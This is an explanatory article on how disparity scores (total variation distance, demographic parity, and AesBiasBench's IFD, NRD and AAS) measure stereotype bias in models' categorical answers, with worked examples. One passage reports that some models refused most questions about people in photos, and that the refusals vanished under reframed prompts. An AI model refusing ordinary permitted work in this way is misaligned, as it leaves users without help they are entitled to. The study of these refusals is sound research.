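# Measuring stereotype bias in categorical model outputs with total variation distance and demographic parity

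## What does a disparity score for categorical answers measure?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes in images and text and replies in text. Users often want replies they can count, so they give the model a fixed list of answers, such as "positive", "normal" or "negative" for the quality of a photograph, or "Nurse", "Doctor" or "Cannot tell" for the job of the person in a portrait. An answer from such a list is a categorical output. A disparity score measures how much a model's categorical outputs differ between demographic groups. Researchers calculate it by tallying the answers for each group and measuring the distance between the tallies.

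A disparity score is usually meant to find stereotype bias, which occurs when a model answers according to fixed assumptions about a group. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models for this bias by having them judge photographs for technical quality, overall appeal and the emotion each photograph evokes. The prompts named a gender, an age band or a level of education. Gender, age and education are the categories in such a test, and "female" is one identity within gender.

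### Two ways to vary the group

AesBiasBench keeps the image and the task the same and changes only an opening clause, such as "As a male" or "As a female". A default version omits the clause. Li and colleagues reason that any difference in the answers must then come from the identity and not from the wording, which is right as long as the model does not also vary its answers at random.

The other common design keeps the question fixed and changes the person in the picture. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tests eight models on 38 multiple-choice questions about hiring, law and healthcare, pairing every question with each of 1,505 photographs of real faces. In real photographs, however, people from different groups may also differ in clothing, pose, lighting and surroundings. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues,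 2026) gives the example of kitchen utensils, which tend to appear in pictures of women, so a model that reacts to the utensils will seem to react to gender.

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to separate the effect of the face from that of the scene. They made ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people in six occupations, changing the race and gender of the face and keeping the rest of the scene. They then compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's salary guesses for these images with its guesses for ordinary photographs from an earlier benchmark. The distance between the answers for men and the overall answers was 11.7 on their scale with ordinary photographs and 4.7 with edited ones. Context does not always increase the distance, since on a question about education the distance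 for Black faces was smaller with ordinary photographs (2.5 against 4.9).

Models also refuse questions about a person in a picture. Hirota and colleagues drew 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks that ask such questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100% of them, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-5 between 49% and 97%. When they instead attached the photograph as if it showed the user and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person, refusals fell to zero.

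The two designs use the same arithmetic but attach the group to different people. With the prompt "As a female", the model is meant to adopt a woman's taste, so a gap between prompts reflects its assumptions about how women see photographs. When the model is shown a female face, the woman is the person being judged, and a gap between faces reflects how the model judges women.

### From tallies to a distance

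Suppose that a model judges 100 images twice, once "as a male" and once "as a female", and gives these answers. (The example and the calculations on it are illustrative and come from no published study.)

| Answer | As a male | As a female | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| normal | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| negative | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The male and female columns are group-conditional distributions, which give each answer's share of all answers for one identity. The pooled column is the overall distribution, which gives each answer's share of all 200 answers. Chen and colleagues define both distributions the same way for their multiple-choice questions. The overall distribution differs from the no-identity output, which is what the model answers when the prompt names no identity. Measuring that output would require another run through the images.

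Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far apart two such distributions lie. For distributions P and Q over the same list of answers k, it is

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ |P(k) − Q(k)|

The TVD is half the sum of the absolute gaps between two distributions, taken answer by answer. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The gaps between the male and female columns are 0.20, 0 and 0.20, which add up to 0.40, so the TVD is 0.20. The gaps between either column and the pooled one are 0.10, 0 and 0.10, so the TVD is 0.10. The second distance is half the first because the pool of two equally large groups lies midway between them. Anyone comparing two published scores therefore has to know whether each one measures the distance between two identities or between an identity and the pool.

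One way to read the 0.20 is as a share of answers that would have to change. Turn 20 of the 100 female answers from negative to positive and the columns match; no smaller number of changes will do it. This concerns the tallies and not the individual images. At least 20 images must have received different answers under the two prompts, but the same table could arise if all 100 had. (Let 40 images go from positive to negative, 10 from positive to normal, 30 from normal to positive and 20 from negative to normal.)

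TVD is also the largest gap in probability over any set of answers. If "normal" and "negative" are grouped as "not positive", the shares are 50% for male and 70% for female, a gap of 0.20. Some sets, such as "normal" alone, have no gap, and none has a gap above 0.20. This interpretation matters more when the list of answers is long. AesBiasBench offers eight emotions in its emotion task. If four of them each came up 5 percentage points more often for women and the other four 5 points less often, no single emotion would show a gap above 0.05, but the TVD would still be 0.20.

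TVD is half the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute gaps. Halving corrects for double counting, since an answer that moves between options is counted once at the option it leaves and again at the one it reaches. The L1 distance between the male and female columns is 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 2. The Identity Frequency Disparity (IFD) score in AesBiasBench is also built from gaps that aren't halved.

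Subtracting TVD from 1 gives the overlap of the two distributions, which is 80% in the example. Overlap is easy to misjudge. In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) played recordings of human voices to audio models, sorted the free-text replies into attributes such as recommended hobbies, and scored the differences with a version of TVD on a scale of 0 to 100. Their highest score was 46, between male and female speakers. With two groups, their score is 100 times the TVD, so a score of 46 means the distributions overlap by 54%, although they take it to mean that one group's distribution "barely overlaps with another".

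TVD does not depend on the order of the answers. If the female answers had been 30/50/20, with 20 answers moving from positive to normal instead of to negative, the TVD from the male column would still be 0.20. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which compares language models' answers with people's responses, uses TVD only for unordered answers. For ordered scales it uses the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far along the scale the answers have moved.

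TVD has long been standard in software. Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a bias-checking tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes it among the measures that users can calculate on raw data before they train a model, according to AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics*. The same arithmetic works on a model's answers. AWS's *Total Variation Distance (TVD)* uses the example of applicants whom a college accepts, waitlists or rejects, and explains the measure as how many outcomes in one group would have to change to match the other. Its worked formula mistakenly subtracts counts instead of shares. With 1,000 applicants in one group, 100 in the other, and identical rates of acceptance, waitlisting and rejection, half the sum of the differences in counts is 450 instead of zero. Users have to divide each count by the size of its group first. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, and AWS's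 *Clarify availability change* describes the tool's bias metrics as standardized arithmetic that users can reproduce in their own code.

### Demographic parity as the zero point

Demographic parity is the condition that the distribution of answers is the same for every identity. When it holds, the TVD between each group's distribution and the overall distribution is zero, and so is the TVD between any two groups. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023) state the condition for yes/no decisions in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*. For example, a lender must approve the same proportion of applicants in each group. With only two possible answers, the TVD between two groups is the gap between their approval rates.

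When a question has three or more possible answers, two groups can match on one answer and still differ on the others. An analyst who checked only "normal" in the example would find 30% for both identities and might wrongly conclude that parity holds. FairLens (Khazaie et al.) does compare single rates, but it first marks certain answers as adverse, such as "Suspect" in a legal question, and then reports the largest gap in the rate of adverse answers between any two groups. TVD over the whole list doesn't require anyone to decide which answers are bad, but it also doesn't show which group received the worse ones.

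*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses TVD to define statistical parity. A decision procedure satisfies statistical parity between two groups "up to bias ε" if the TVD between the groups' outcome distributions is at most ε. For the invented model, the smallest such ε is 0.20. Dwork and colleagues note that this bound also caps the gap in probability for every set of outcomes, but they argue that parity is inadequate as a definition of fairness.

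Sociologists had been using the same formula for decades, calling it the dissimilarity index. They compare how two groups are distributed across a city's neighborhoods, which take the place of answers, and read the result as the share of one group that would have to move to match the other's distribution. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, a 1955 article by Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Duncan made the index the standard measure of segregation for the next 20 years, although researchers now recognize that randomness also contributes to it.

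### Difference, stereotype and harm

A TVD of 0.20 shows that the answers in a test differ by group. It does not show that the difference matches a stereotype or does harm, though readers of a bias score tend to conclude both.

Part of the difficulty is the word "bias". Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, made an early proposal to define social bias as a divergence, the extent to which the observed associations between a concept, such as "scientist", and a set of groups differ from reference associations that the investigator has to state. The reference might be equal association with every group, national labor statistics, or the model's training data, and the same model can be biased relative to one and unbiased relative to another. Their default distance is L1, which they apply to the groups' shares within a concept, not to the shares of answers within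 a group. In the example, this would mean asking what share of the 60 negative answers each group accounts for (40 are for "female", or two-thirds). The AesBiasBench score called Normalized Representation Disparity (NRD) starts from a similar question. Under such a definition, calling a model biased means that its associations differ from the reference, so the label is a criticism only if someone has defended that reference.

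*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) explicitly separates bias from fairness, which it leaves to others. Under its working definition, a model is socially unbiased if it gives identical responses to identical inputs regardless of group. This test is stricter than a TVD of zero because it applies to each input. A model that split its answers 50/30/20 for both identities but put different images in each category would satisfy demographic parity and still fail this test.

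Establishing a stereotype requires checking which answers differ between groups, and in which direction, then comparing that pattern with a belief people hold about the group. The TVD in the example would still be 0.20 if the labels "male" and "female" were swapped. AWS warns of the same limitation for a related family of distances in *Lp-norm (LP)*, where the result is never negative and so cannot reveal bias in the reverse direction. Lin and colleagues therefore examined the replies as well. They found that DeSTA, the model with the score of 46, disproportionately recommended cooking and yoga to female speakers and hiking and martial arts to male speakers, in line with gender stereotypes documented in social psychology. That comparison supports the charge of stereotyping, which the score alone could not do because it would also have been 46 if the hobbies had been reversed.

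The harm a disparity does depends on how the answers are used. A gap of 0.20 matters less in an app that sorts holiday pictures than in loan decisions. Lee and colleagues distinguish allocational harm, the uneven distribution of resources or opportunities, from representational harm, such as an unfavorable portrayal of a group, and Bommasani and Liang add psychological harm. Li and colleagues accept that some variation may reflect real differences in taste and may even be desirable in a recommendation service, so they also compare the models' answers with those of human raters from the same groups.

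Harm is also possible when there is hardly any gap between groups. Some FairLens questions ask for a judgment that no face can support, so "Cannot tell" is the only sound answer. Llama 3.2 Vision made an unfounded judgment instead 99.0% of the time, and that rate varied by only 0.7 percentage points between groups, the smallest gap of the eight models. Its gap in adverse answers was 6.2 points, the largest of the eight.

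## How are scores from group and overall distributions calculated?

Li and colleagues calculate two bias scores from the same answers in AesBiasBench. For Identity Frequency Disparity (IFD), they add up the differences between each identity's answer distribution and the pooled distribution. For Normalized Representation Disparity (NRD), they calculate the fraction of each answer that goes to each identity and compare it with an equal share. The two scores give opposite results on one of the benchmark's three tasks.

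### Images, prompts and models

The photographs in AesBiasBench come from PARA, a database that Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes*. PARA holds 31,220 images, most of them from Flickr. About 25 of the 438 raters assessed each image, scoring its quality and aesthetic appeal and choosing its dominant emotion from a list of eight. The raters also gave their age, gender and education.

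Li and colleagues use the same three categories. Gender has two identities (male and female), age has five (18–21, 22–25, 26–29, 30–34 and 35–40), and education has five (junior high school, senior high school, technical secondary school, junior college and university).

The tasks come from *AesBench* (2024), a benchmark that uses expert labels to test models' judgments of images. In the perception task, the model judges technical qualities such as sharpness, exposure and lighting. In the assessment task, it judges composition and overall attractiveness. Both tasks allow three answers: positive, normal and negative. In the empathy task, the model names the emotion the image evokes or conveys, choosing from PARA's list of amusement, excitement, contentment, awe, disgust, sadness, fear and neutral. Li and colleagues leave out a fourth *AesBench* task, interpretation.

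Every personalized prompt opens with a clause naming the identity, then describes the task, lists the answers and asks for one word. It ends with an instruction to use any additional context only implicitly and not to mention it. This instruction affects how the scores can be interpreted, because a model that changes its answers with the identity may just be following it.

Each image needs 13 prompts per task, one for each of the 12 identities and a default prompt that names none, which makes 39 prompts across the three tasks. Each model therefore gives about 1.2 million answers for the whole PARA dataset. IFD and NRD do not use PARA's human ratings.

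Sixteen of the 19 models are open: six sizes of InternVL2.5 from 1 billion (1B) to 38 billion (38B) parameters, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and eight others. The three closed models are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer generations have replaced most of these models, so the results are more useful for seeing how the scores behave than for judging current systems.

### Identity Frequency Disparity

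IFD starts from the group-conditional distributions. For a task t, the formula is

IFD(t) = 1 / (n_Φ × n_O) × Σₖ Σ_G Σ_g |p(g,k) − p(G,k)|

with

p(g,k) = n(g,k) / Σᵣ n(g,r)

The symbols have these meanings:

- k is one answer, such as "positive", and n_O is the number of answers on the list.
- G is one category, such as gender, and n_Φ is the number of categories.
- g is one identity within the category, such as "female".
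- n(g,k) is the number of times the model gave answer k when the prompt named identity g.
- p(g,k) is that number divided by the total for all answers r on the list, which makes it the group-conditional share of answer k.
- p(G,k) is the share of answer k in the pool of all identities in the category.

For each identity and answer, the analyst takes the absolute difference between the answer's share of that identity's outputs and its share of the pooled outputs. The analyst then adds these differences over all answers, identities and categories, and divides the sum by the number of categories times the number of answers.

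In AesBiasBench, the model judges the same images under every identity. If it always picks an answer from the list, each identity has equal weight in the pool, and p(G,k) is the plain average of the identities' shares. Replies outside the list are excluded from both the identity shares and the pooled share. A model that refused to judge half of the images "as a female" could therefore still have an IFD of zero if its remaining answers had the same distribution as the male ones.

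The invented model has one category, gender, and three possible answers. For each of the two genders, the gaps from the pooled distribution are 0.10, 0 and 0.10. The six gaps add up to 0.40, and dividing by the number of categories times the number of answers (1 × 3) gives an IFD of 0.133.

It takes one step to rewrite the formula in terms of TVD. Because TVD halves the sum of the gaps, the gaps for any one identity add up to twice its TVD from the pool. Substituting this into the formula gives

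IFD(t) = 2 / (n_Φ × n_O) × Σ_G Σ_g TVD(g, G)

where TVD(g, G) is the distance between the distribution for identity g and the pooled distribution for its category. In the example both distances are 0.10. Their sum is 0.20, and two-thirds of that is again 0.133.

Li and colleagues accurately describe IFD as "based on total variation distance" (TVD), but it is not itself a TVD. Unlike TVD, its formula has no factor of one half and divides by the number of answers. It also does not divide by the number of identities, as an average would. IFD's maximum depends on the number of identities and answers, so it can exceed 1, the upper limit of any TVD. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scored 1.15 in a further test on artworks.

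An IFD is easier to read as a multiple of the average gap between an identity's share of an answer and the pool's share. AesBiasBench has 12 identities in three categories, or four per category, so its IFD is four times the average gap. An IFD of 0.40 would mean an average gap of 10 percentage points. The invented model has two identities in one category, so its IFD of 0.133 is twice its average gap of 0.067.

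Because all categories go into one score, adding a category can lower it. Suppose the invented model also judges the 100 images under five age prompts, and age makes no difference to its answers. The gaps still add up to 0.40, but the divisor doubles to 2 × 3, so IFD drops to 0.067 even though the model treats men and women exactly as before. Combining the categories also means that readers cannot tell from a high IFD whether gender, age or education produced it. Nor do the categories have equal weight. In AesBiasBench, gender supplies two of the 12 distances in the sum, while age and education supply five each.

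IFD is zero only if every identity has the same distribution as its category's pool, a condition called demographic parity. When Li and colleagues introduce the score, they describe a slightly different condition, in which a model gives the same distribution of answers whether or not the prompt includes an identity. The formula does not test this second condition because it does not use the answers to prompts without an identity.

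### Normalized Representation Disparity

NRD uses the same tally, read across the rows instead of down the columns. The invented model gave 80 positive answers, 50 "as a male" and 30 "as a female", so the group shares of the positive answer are 62.5% and 37.5%. If identity made no difference to the tally, each gender would receive half of every answer, and each of five age bands would receive a fifth.

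Li and colleagues also split the tally by image type, such as portrait, animal or night scene. The group share of answer k for images of type m is

q(g,k,m) = n(g,k,m) / Σₕ n(h,k,m)

Here n(g,k,m) is the number of times the model gave answer k for identity g on images of type m, and h runs over all the identities in the category. With n_G identities the equal share is 1/n_G, and the score is

NRD(t) = (1 / n_O) × Σₖ √[ (1 / n_G) × Σ_g Σₘ (q(g,k,m) − 1/n_G)² ]

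For each answer, the analyst subtracts the equal share from every group share, squares each difference, and adds the squares over identities and image types. The analyst then divides the sum by the number of identities and takes the square root. NRD is the average of these roots over all the answers on the list.

If all 100 images in the example belong to a single type, the calculation runs as follows.

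| Answer | Male answers | Female answers | Male share | Female share | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 50 | 30 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| normal | 30 | 30 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| negative | 20 | 40 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.167 |

With two identities and one image type, each root is the distance of either share from one half. The roots add up to 0.292, and dividing by three gives an NRD of 0.097. "Positive" and "negative" contribute equally to IFD because the male and female counts differ by 20 in both rows, but "negative" contributes more to NRD because 20 is a larger fraction of the 60 negative answers than of the 80 positive ones.

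The earlier Affinity Bias Score, from *Subtle Biases Need Subtler Measures* (Kumar, Yunusov and Emami, 2024), uses the same root as NRD. The researchers had language models write short texts, such as poems and stories, under prompts that named different identities. A model then picked the best text from each set, and the score is the standard deviation of the identities' shares of wins. Shares of 70%, 20% and 10% give about 0.262, and shares of 40%, 30% and 30% give about 0.047. Since shares always add up to 1, their average is the equal share, so the standard deviation equals NRD's root for one answer and one image type.

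Kumar and colleagues measure a choice between identities, so favoring one means disfavoring another. In AesBiasBench, the model judges each image separately for each identity and can give the same answer for all of them. Kumar and colleagues also print the favored identity next to each score, whereas NRD and TVD don't show which identity is favored. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gender score was 0.171 and the favored identity was "man"; with Mixtral, the score was 0.059 and the favored identity was "non-binary".

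Squaring also makes NRD sensitive to how a difference is spread across identities. For one answer and five age bands, the root is 0.100 if one band receives 40% of the answers and the other four receive 15% each. It is 0.082 if two bands receive 30% each and the other three share the remaining 40% equally. The absolute deviations from the equal share of 20% add up to 0.40 in both cases, so a score based on their sum would be the same.

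Li and colleagues sum over image types and divide by the number of identities and the number of answers, but not by the number of types, so the maximum NRD rises with the number of types. A share is undefined when no identity received a given answer for an image type, as would happen if the model never chose "disgust" for a photograph of a plant. The formula has no rule for this case, which is more likely with eight emotions than with three ratings.

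Yang and colleagues sorted PARA's images into nine kinds of scene, including food, plus "others", and aimed for nearly 10% of the images in each kind. Li and colleagues follow this scheme but leave out food, so they list only nine types including "others". They do not explain whether they dropped the food photographs from NRD or counted them under another type, which anyone trying to reproduce the score would need to know.

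Li and colleagues' verbal description of NRD can also mislead. In their overview figure, they describe it as the difference in "selection rate" between each group and the overall category, within image types. For positive answers in the example, that would mean comparing 50% with 40%, as IFD does, but the formula compares 62.5% with 50%.

The invented model's 200 answers therefore yield four different numbers, depending on the score.

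| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| TVD between male and female | ½ × (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) | 0.200 |
| Mean TVD from identity to pool | (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 | 0.100 |
| IFD | (0.20 + 0.20) / 3 | 0.133 |
| NRD with one image type | (0.125 + 0 + 0.167) / 3 | 0.097 |

### Bias results on PARA

In their results, Li and colleagues call the scores Identity Fairness Deviation and Normalized Response Deviation but keep the abbreviations. They find substantial differences by identity across the models, and IFD is consistently lower in the InternVL2.5 family than in the others. Within that family, larger models have lower IFD. The 1B model has the highest score, followed by 2B, 4B and 8B, and Li and colleagues describe the 26B and 38B models as the most stable and fair.

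They report similar trends in other families, but the evidence is thin because Qwen2.5-VL is the only other family they tested in more than one size, with just two models. They suggest that larger models may do better partly because developers train them on broader and more balanced data, but the comparison does not separate the effects of training data and size. In their conclusion, they also extend the trend to NRD. However, their analysis of model size on PARA uses IFD, and in the test on artworks the 38B model had a higher NRD than the 26B model in every category.

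NRD has no sum over categories, so Li and colleagues can report it separately for gender, age and education. They find that gender is a major influence, with notably higher scores across the models. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because the maximum NRD is higher for two identities than for five. For example, a gender score of 0.3 and an age score of 0.25 would not establish that gender has more influence than age.

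Gender might also matter less alongside other categories. In *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with two newer models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. They used the same 50 city photographs throughout and varied the person described in the prompt. Two genders, two levels of economic status, two political orientations and three personalities gave 24 profiles. They ran each profile 50 times on each photograph, for about 60,000 responses per model. Each response included a caption, a sentiment label, a written justification and up to five tags from a fixed list of 593.

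A model can choose several tags per image, so the tags do not form a distribution with one answer per image. da Silva and colleagues therefore compared responses in pairs without pooling them. For each pair, they divided the number of tags the two responses shared by the number of distinct tags across both. For example, two sets of three tags with two in common would score 2/4, or 0.5. They then checked whether pairs with the same gender, or the same economic status, overlapped more than pairs that differed.

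Economic status made the largest difference to the tags in both models, while gender's effects were smaller or varied by model. Tags from different profiles overlapped 11.7% less than tags from the same profile for Qwen3-VL and 25.1% less for Gemma 4. Captions, which they compared by meaning, were only 2.3% and 3.7% less similar. They also cite earlier work in which sentiment labels, the output closest to AesBiasBench's positive, normal and negative, varied little between personas. These results don't contradict AesBiasBench's finding on gender, which came from different models, images and scores. But AesBiasBench did not vary economic status, so its results rank gender only against age and education.

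In one detailed example from the empathy task, Li and colleagues use the group shares q(g,k,m) to show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned fear more often to female, younger and less educated identities. Equal shares would be one-half for each gender and one-fifth for each age band or education level.

IFD and NRD also disagree on the empathy task. IFD was lower there than on perception or assessment, and Li and colleagues conclude that "the default models are fairer in the Empathy task". They combine IFD with a comparison between human ratings and the models' default answers, although IFD contains no default answers. With NRD, however, they find strong biases that are "particularly evident" in the same task. Both scores use the same replies to the same prompts, so the disagreement must come from how the scores are calculated.

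## What does the parity baseline treat as unbiased?

A disparity score measures how far a model's answers are from a baseline, the distribution of answers that would score zero. Changing the baseline can change the result as much as changing the formula. Researchers have used four kinds of baseline for categorical outputs.

IFD uses the pooled distribution as its baseline, so any distribution of answers counts as unbiased as long as every identity receives it. Researchers who use the no-identity output as the baseline assume that the model's default is neutral. Researchers can also choose a target, such as equal shares for every group, but they have to justify it. If they use data on real groups, such as the ratings men and women gave the same photographs, they assume that the data are sound and that a model should reproduce the differences in them.

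The invented model answered 50/30/20 "as a male" and 30/30/40 "as a female". For illustration, suppose also that it answers 50/30/20 when the prompt names no identity, that a panel of photographers rated the same images 40/40/20, and that among ordinary raters, men gave 45/30/25 and women gave 40/30/30. The TVDs are as follows.

| Baseline | "As a male" | "As a female" |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled distribution (40/30/30) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
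| No-identity output (50/30/20) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Chosen target: the photographers' ratings (40/40/20) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Raters of the same gender | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The outputs for two equally large groups are always the same distance from their pooled output, so neither gender can stand out when the pool is the baseline. If the baseline is the no-identity output instead, the whole gap is in the output for women. A reader could conclude that the model makes assumptions about women and none about men, or just as reasonably that its default viewer is a man.

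### The condition and the formula in AesBiasBench

Li and colleagues write their condition for an unbiased model as an equation:

P(answer k with identity g) = P(answer k with no identity)

This is a stricter test than an IFD of zero, which requires only that the identities match the pool.

If every identity's distribution equals the no-identity output, then the identities also match one another, so IFD is zero. But IFD can also be zero when the identities' distributions differ from the no-identity output. Suppose a model's ratings of photographs split 70/20/10 with no identity in the prompt and 40/30/30 under both gender prompts. IFD is zero because the two genders match, but naming either gender lowers the share of positive ratings from 70% to 40%, and both distributions have a TVD of 0.30 from the no-identity output.

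Each category has its own pool, so a model that answered 40/30/30 to every gender prompt and 60/30/10 to every age prompt would also have an IFD of zero, even though at least one of those distributions must differ from the model's output when the prompt names no identity.

An analyst could measure the shift common to all identities as the TVD between the pooled output and the no-identity output. Li and colleagues already have the no-identity answers from their default prompts.

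Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) score the two comparisons separately in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*. They asked five image generators for pictures of eight everyday objects, such as cars and laptops. For each object, a base prompt mentioned no group, and nine other prompts asked for the same object "for women", "for Black people" and so on. They generated 20 images per prompt with each generator, 8,000 in all. A vision-language model then labeled each picture with categorical attributes such as color and body type.

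Their Base vs. Demographic Divergence Score (BDS) compares each group with the base prompt, and their Cross-Demographic Disparity Score (CDS) compares the groups with one another. Both use Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence instead of TVD. To calculate it, one averages the two distributions, measures how far each lies from that average on a logarithmic scale, and takes the mean of the two distances. Like TVD, JS divergence with base-2 logarithms runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, but it is much smaller for moderate gaps. For the invented model's male and female answers, JS divergence is 0.043 and TVD is 0.20.

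Averaged over all models and objects, BDS was highest for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295), and lowest for middle-aged people (0.222) and White people (0.234). So a prompt that mentioned nobody produced objects most like those for middle-aged and White people. The closest group varied by model, and for Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL it was men.

The CDS between men and women for car body type reached its maximum of 1.0, since the generators mostly drew sedans for men and compact cars or hatchbacks for women. That score alone does not show which gender's cars the default resembles. We also couldn't tell from BDS alone how much the men's and women's cars differed, because two groups can be equally far from the default and still differ completely from each other.

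### Comparing the model with human raters

Li and colleagues use a third score, the Aesthetic Alignment Score (AAS), to compare a model's answers with the human ratings in the PARA database. PARA's raters scored quality and appeal from 1 to 5, so Li and colleagues first divide that range into three equal parts, with cut-offs at about 2.33 and 3.67, and label them negative, normal and positive. For each identity g they then calculate

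S(g) = 1 − JS(model's answers, group g's answers)

AAS(g) = S(g) − S̄

where S(g) is the similarity between the model and the human group, and S̄ is the mean similarity for all identities in the category.

Li and colleagues do not specify whether they compare the model's and raters' answers image by image or total the answers first and compare the totals. They convert each single answer into a distribution that puts all its weight on the chosen option, so the JS divergence for one image is 0 if the answers agree and 1 if they differ. If they average these divergences over images, S(g) would be the rate of agreement. If they compare totals, S(g) can be high even when the model and the raters disagree on most images.

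AAS is a relative score that sums to zero within a category. Unless scores tie exactly, one identity is always the best match, even if the model resembles none of them or resembles them all about equally. When we compare totals for the invented model, the no-identity output has a similarity of 0.997 to the men's ratings and 0.989 to the women's. The AAS is therefore +0.004 for men and −0.004 for women, and an analyst counting best matches would record the model as aligned with men.

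When the prompt named no identity, 17 of the 19 models matched women's ratings best on each of the three tasks. On the assessment task, which concerns overall appeal, 17 also matched the 22–25 age band best, and 17 matched university-educated raters best. When the prompts named a gender, women remained the best match for 15 models on perception and 14 on assessment, but 17 models matched men best on empathy.

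Li and colleagues report the changes behind this reversal for 15 of the models. The table gives five of them.

| Model | Change in similarity to men | Change in similarity to women |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.027 | −0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.118 | −0.117 |
| GPT-4o | +0.040 | −0.075 |
| GLM-4V-9B | −0.074 | −0.102 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.029 | +0.020 |

In Li and colleagues' figures, the reversal looks more like a loss of similarity to women than the shift toward male preferences they describe. Similarity to women fell in 13 of the 15 models, while similarity to men rose in nine. The published changes average a gain of 0.010 for men and a loss of 0.069 for women. If the scores compare answers given "as a female" with women's ratings, as seems intended, most models became worse at imitating women when prompted to do so. This is better evidence of stereotyping than a high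 IFD, because a model that accurately reproduced real differences would also have a high IFD.

However, Li and colleagues compared all 17 models with the same human ratings, so the models are not 17 independent pieces of evidence. For example, if women in PARA chose "contentment" more often than men, every model that overused "contentment" would match women best. The count also gives equal weight to Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the changes for men and women differ by 0.405, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where they differ by 0.009.

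GLM-4V-9B became less similar to both genders. That could happen if naming any gender moved its answers in the same direction, a shift IFD cannot detect.

On artworks, five of the seven models that Li and colleagues tested matched holders of bachelor's degrees best by default, and five matched Europeans best. Li and colleagues label the scores for these matches AAS, but most lie between 0.6 and 0.84. Deviations from a category's own mean could hardly be that large, so the scores are probably raw similarities.

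### Chosen targets and real-world data

A model can treat groups equally and still produce outputs that differ greatly from real-world data. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, therefore use two references. An ideal reference is a standard people set, such as equal treatment of all groups, and an empirical reference comes from real-world data. They call a consistent association between a group and a trait "stereotype bias" and a departure from real-world data "deviation bias".

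Wang, Brignac and colleagues asked four language models to invent profiles of people, including each person's politics. When the prompt stated a gender, GPT-4o mini made every man and every woman liberal. The TVD between its two groups is zero, so it satisfies demographic parity for gender. The effect sizes in the paper imply that about 26% of men and 39% of women in the real-world data are liberal, so the TVD between the model's answers and the data is about 0.74 for men and 0.61 for women. Command R+ made 70% of men conservative but only 18% of women, which violates parity and exaggerates a much smaller difference between real men and women. Wang, Brignac and colleagues use the real-world data only as a description. They caution that such data may reflect existing inequities, so a model that reproduces the data isn't necessarily desirable.

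A chosen target avoids this problem but must itself be justified. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) had three language models write stories about people in 25 occupational groups. They set a target of 50% for each gender and 25% for each of four broad ethnic groups, then measured the TVD between the characters' demographics and the target. They chose equal over proportional representation because they wanted to make underrepresented groups more visible and weaken stereotypes.

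The choice of baseline has a large effect on the score. Dimgba and colleagues cite census-style figures for the United States of roughly 59% non-Hispanic White, 19% Hispanic, 14% African American and 6% Asian. Stories that matched these figures would score a TVD of about 0.35 against their target of equal shares, which is worse than the average of 0.235 they report for GPT-4 Turbo before any attempt to reduce its bias.

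NRD and the language-model benchmark HELM also compare group shares with equal shares. In AesBiasBench, the equal share follows from the design, because the model judges the same images for every identity. In the stories, the model's output determines who appears, so treating equal shares as unbiased is a decision about how fiction should represent people.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, start from the differences between real groups and ask whether models exaggerate them. Seven language models answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, on behalf of 1,000 of its respondents. The models answered once with no information about the respondent and once with a profile giving details such as age, education and occupation. For each pair of groups, Zhong and colleagues divided the distance between the model's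 typical answers by the distance between the humans' typical answers. A ratio above 1 means that the model exaggerates the gap. (Applied to TVD, this would give the invented model a ratio of 0.20/0.05, or 4.)

With profiles, the ratio was above 1 for five of the seven models, ranging from 1.03 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.77 for QwQ-32B. GPT-5.1's gap was close to the human gap (0.95), and Llama 3.1 8B's was only about half the human gap (0.52). The ratio compares only the sizes of the gaps, so a model could score 1 while reversing which group holds which view. It is also unstable when the human groups barely differ, because the denominator is then near zero.

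### The case for parity

Some judgments should not depend on who is viewing the image. In the perception task of AesBiasBench, for example, a blurred photograph is blurred for both men and women. If a model's answer changes with the viewer's gender, it is hard to explain the change as a difference in taste.

Tastes vary between people, but knowing someone's group may do little to help predict theirs. In the invented ratings, 45% of men's answers and 40% of women's are "positive", so "positive" is the best guess for either gender. Yet when the invented model answers "as a female", it answers "negative" most often.

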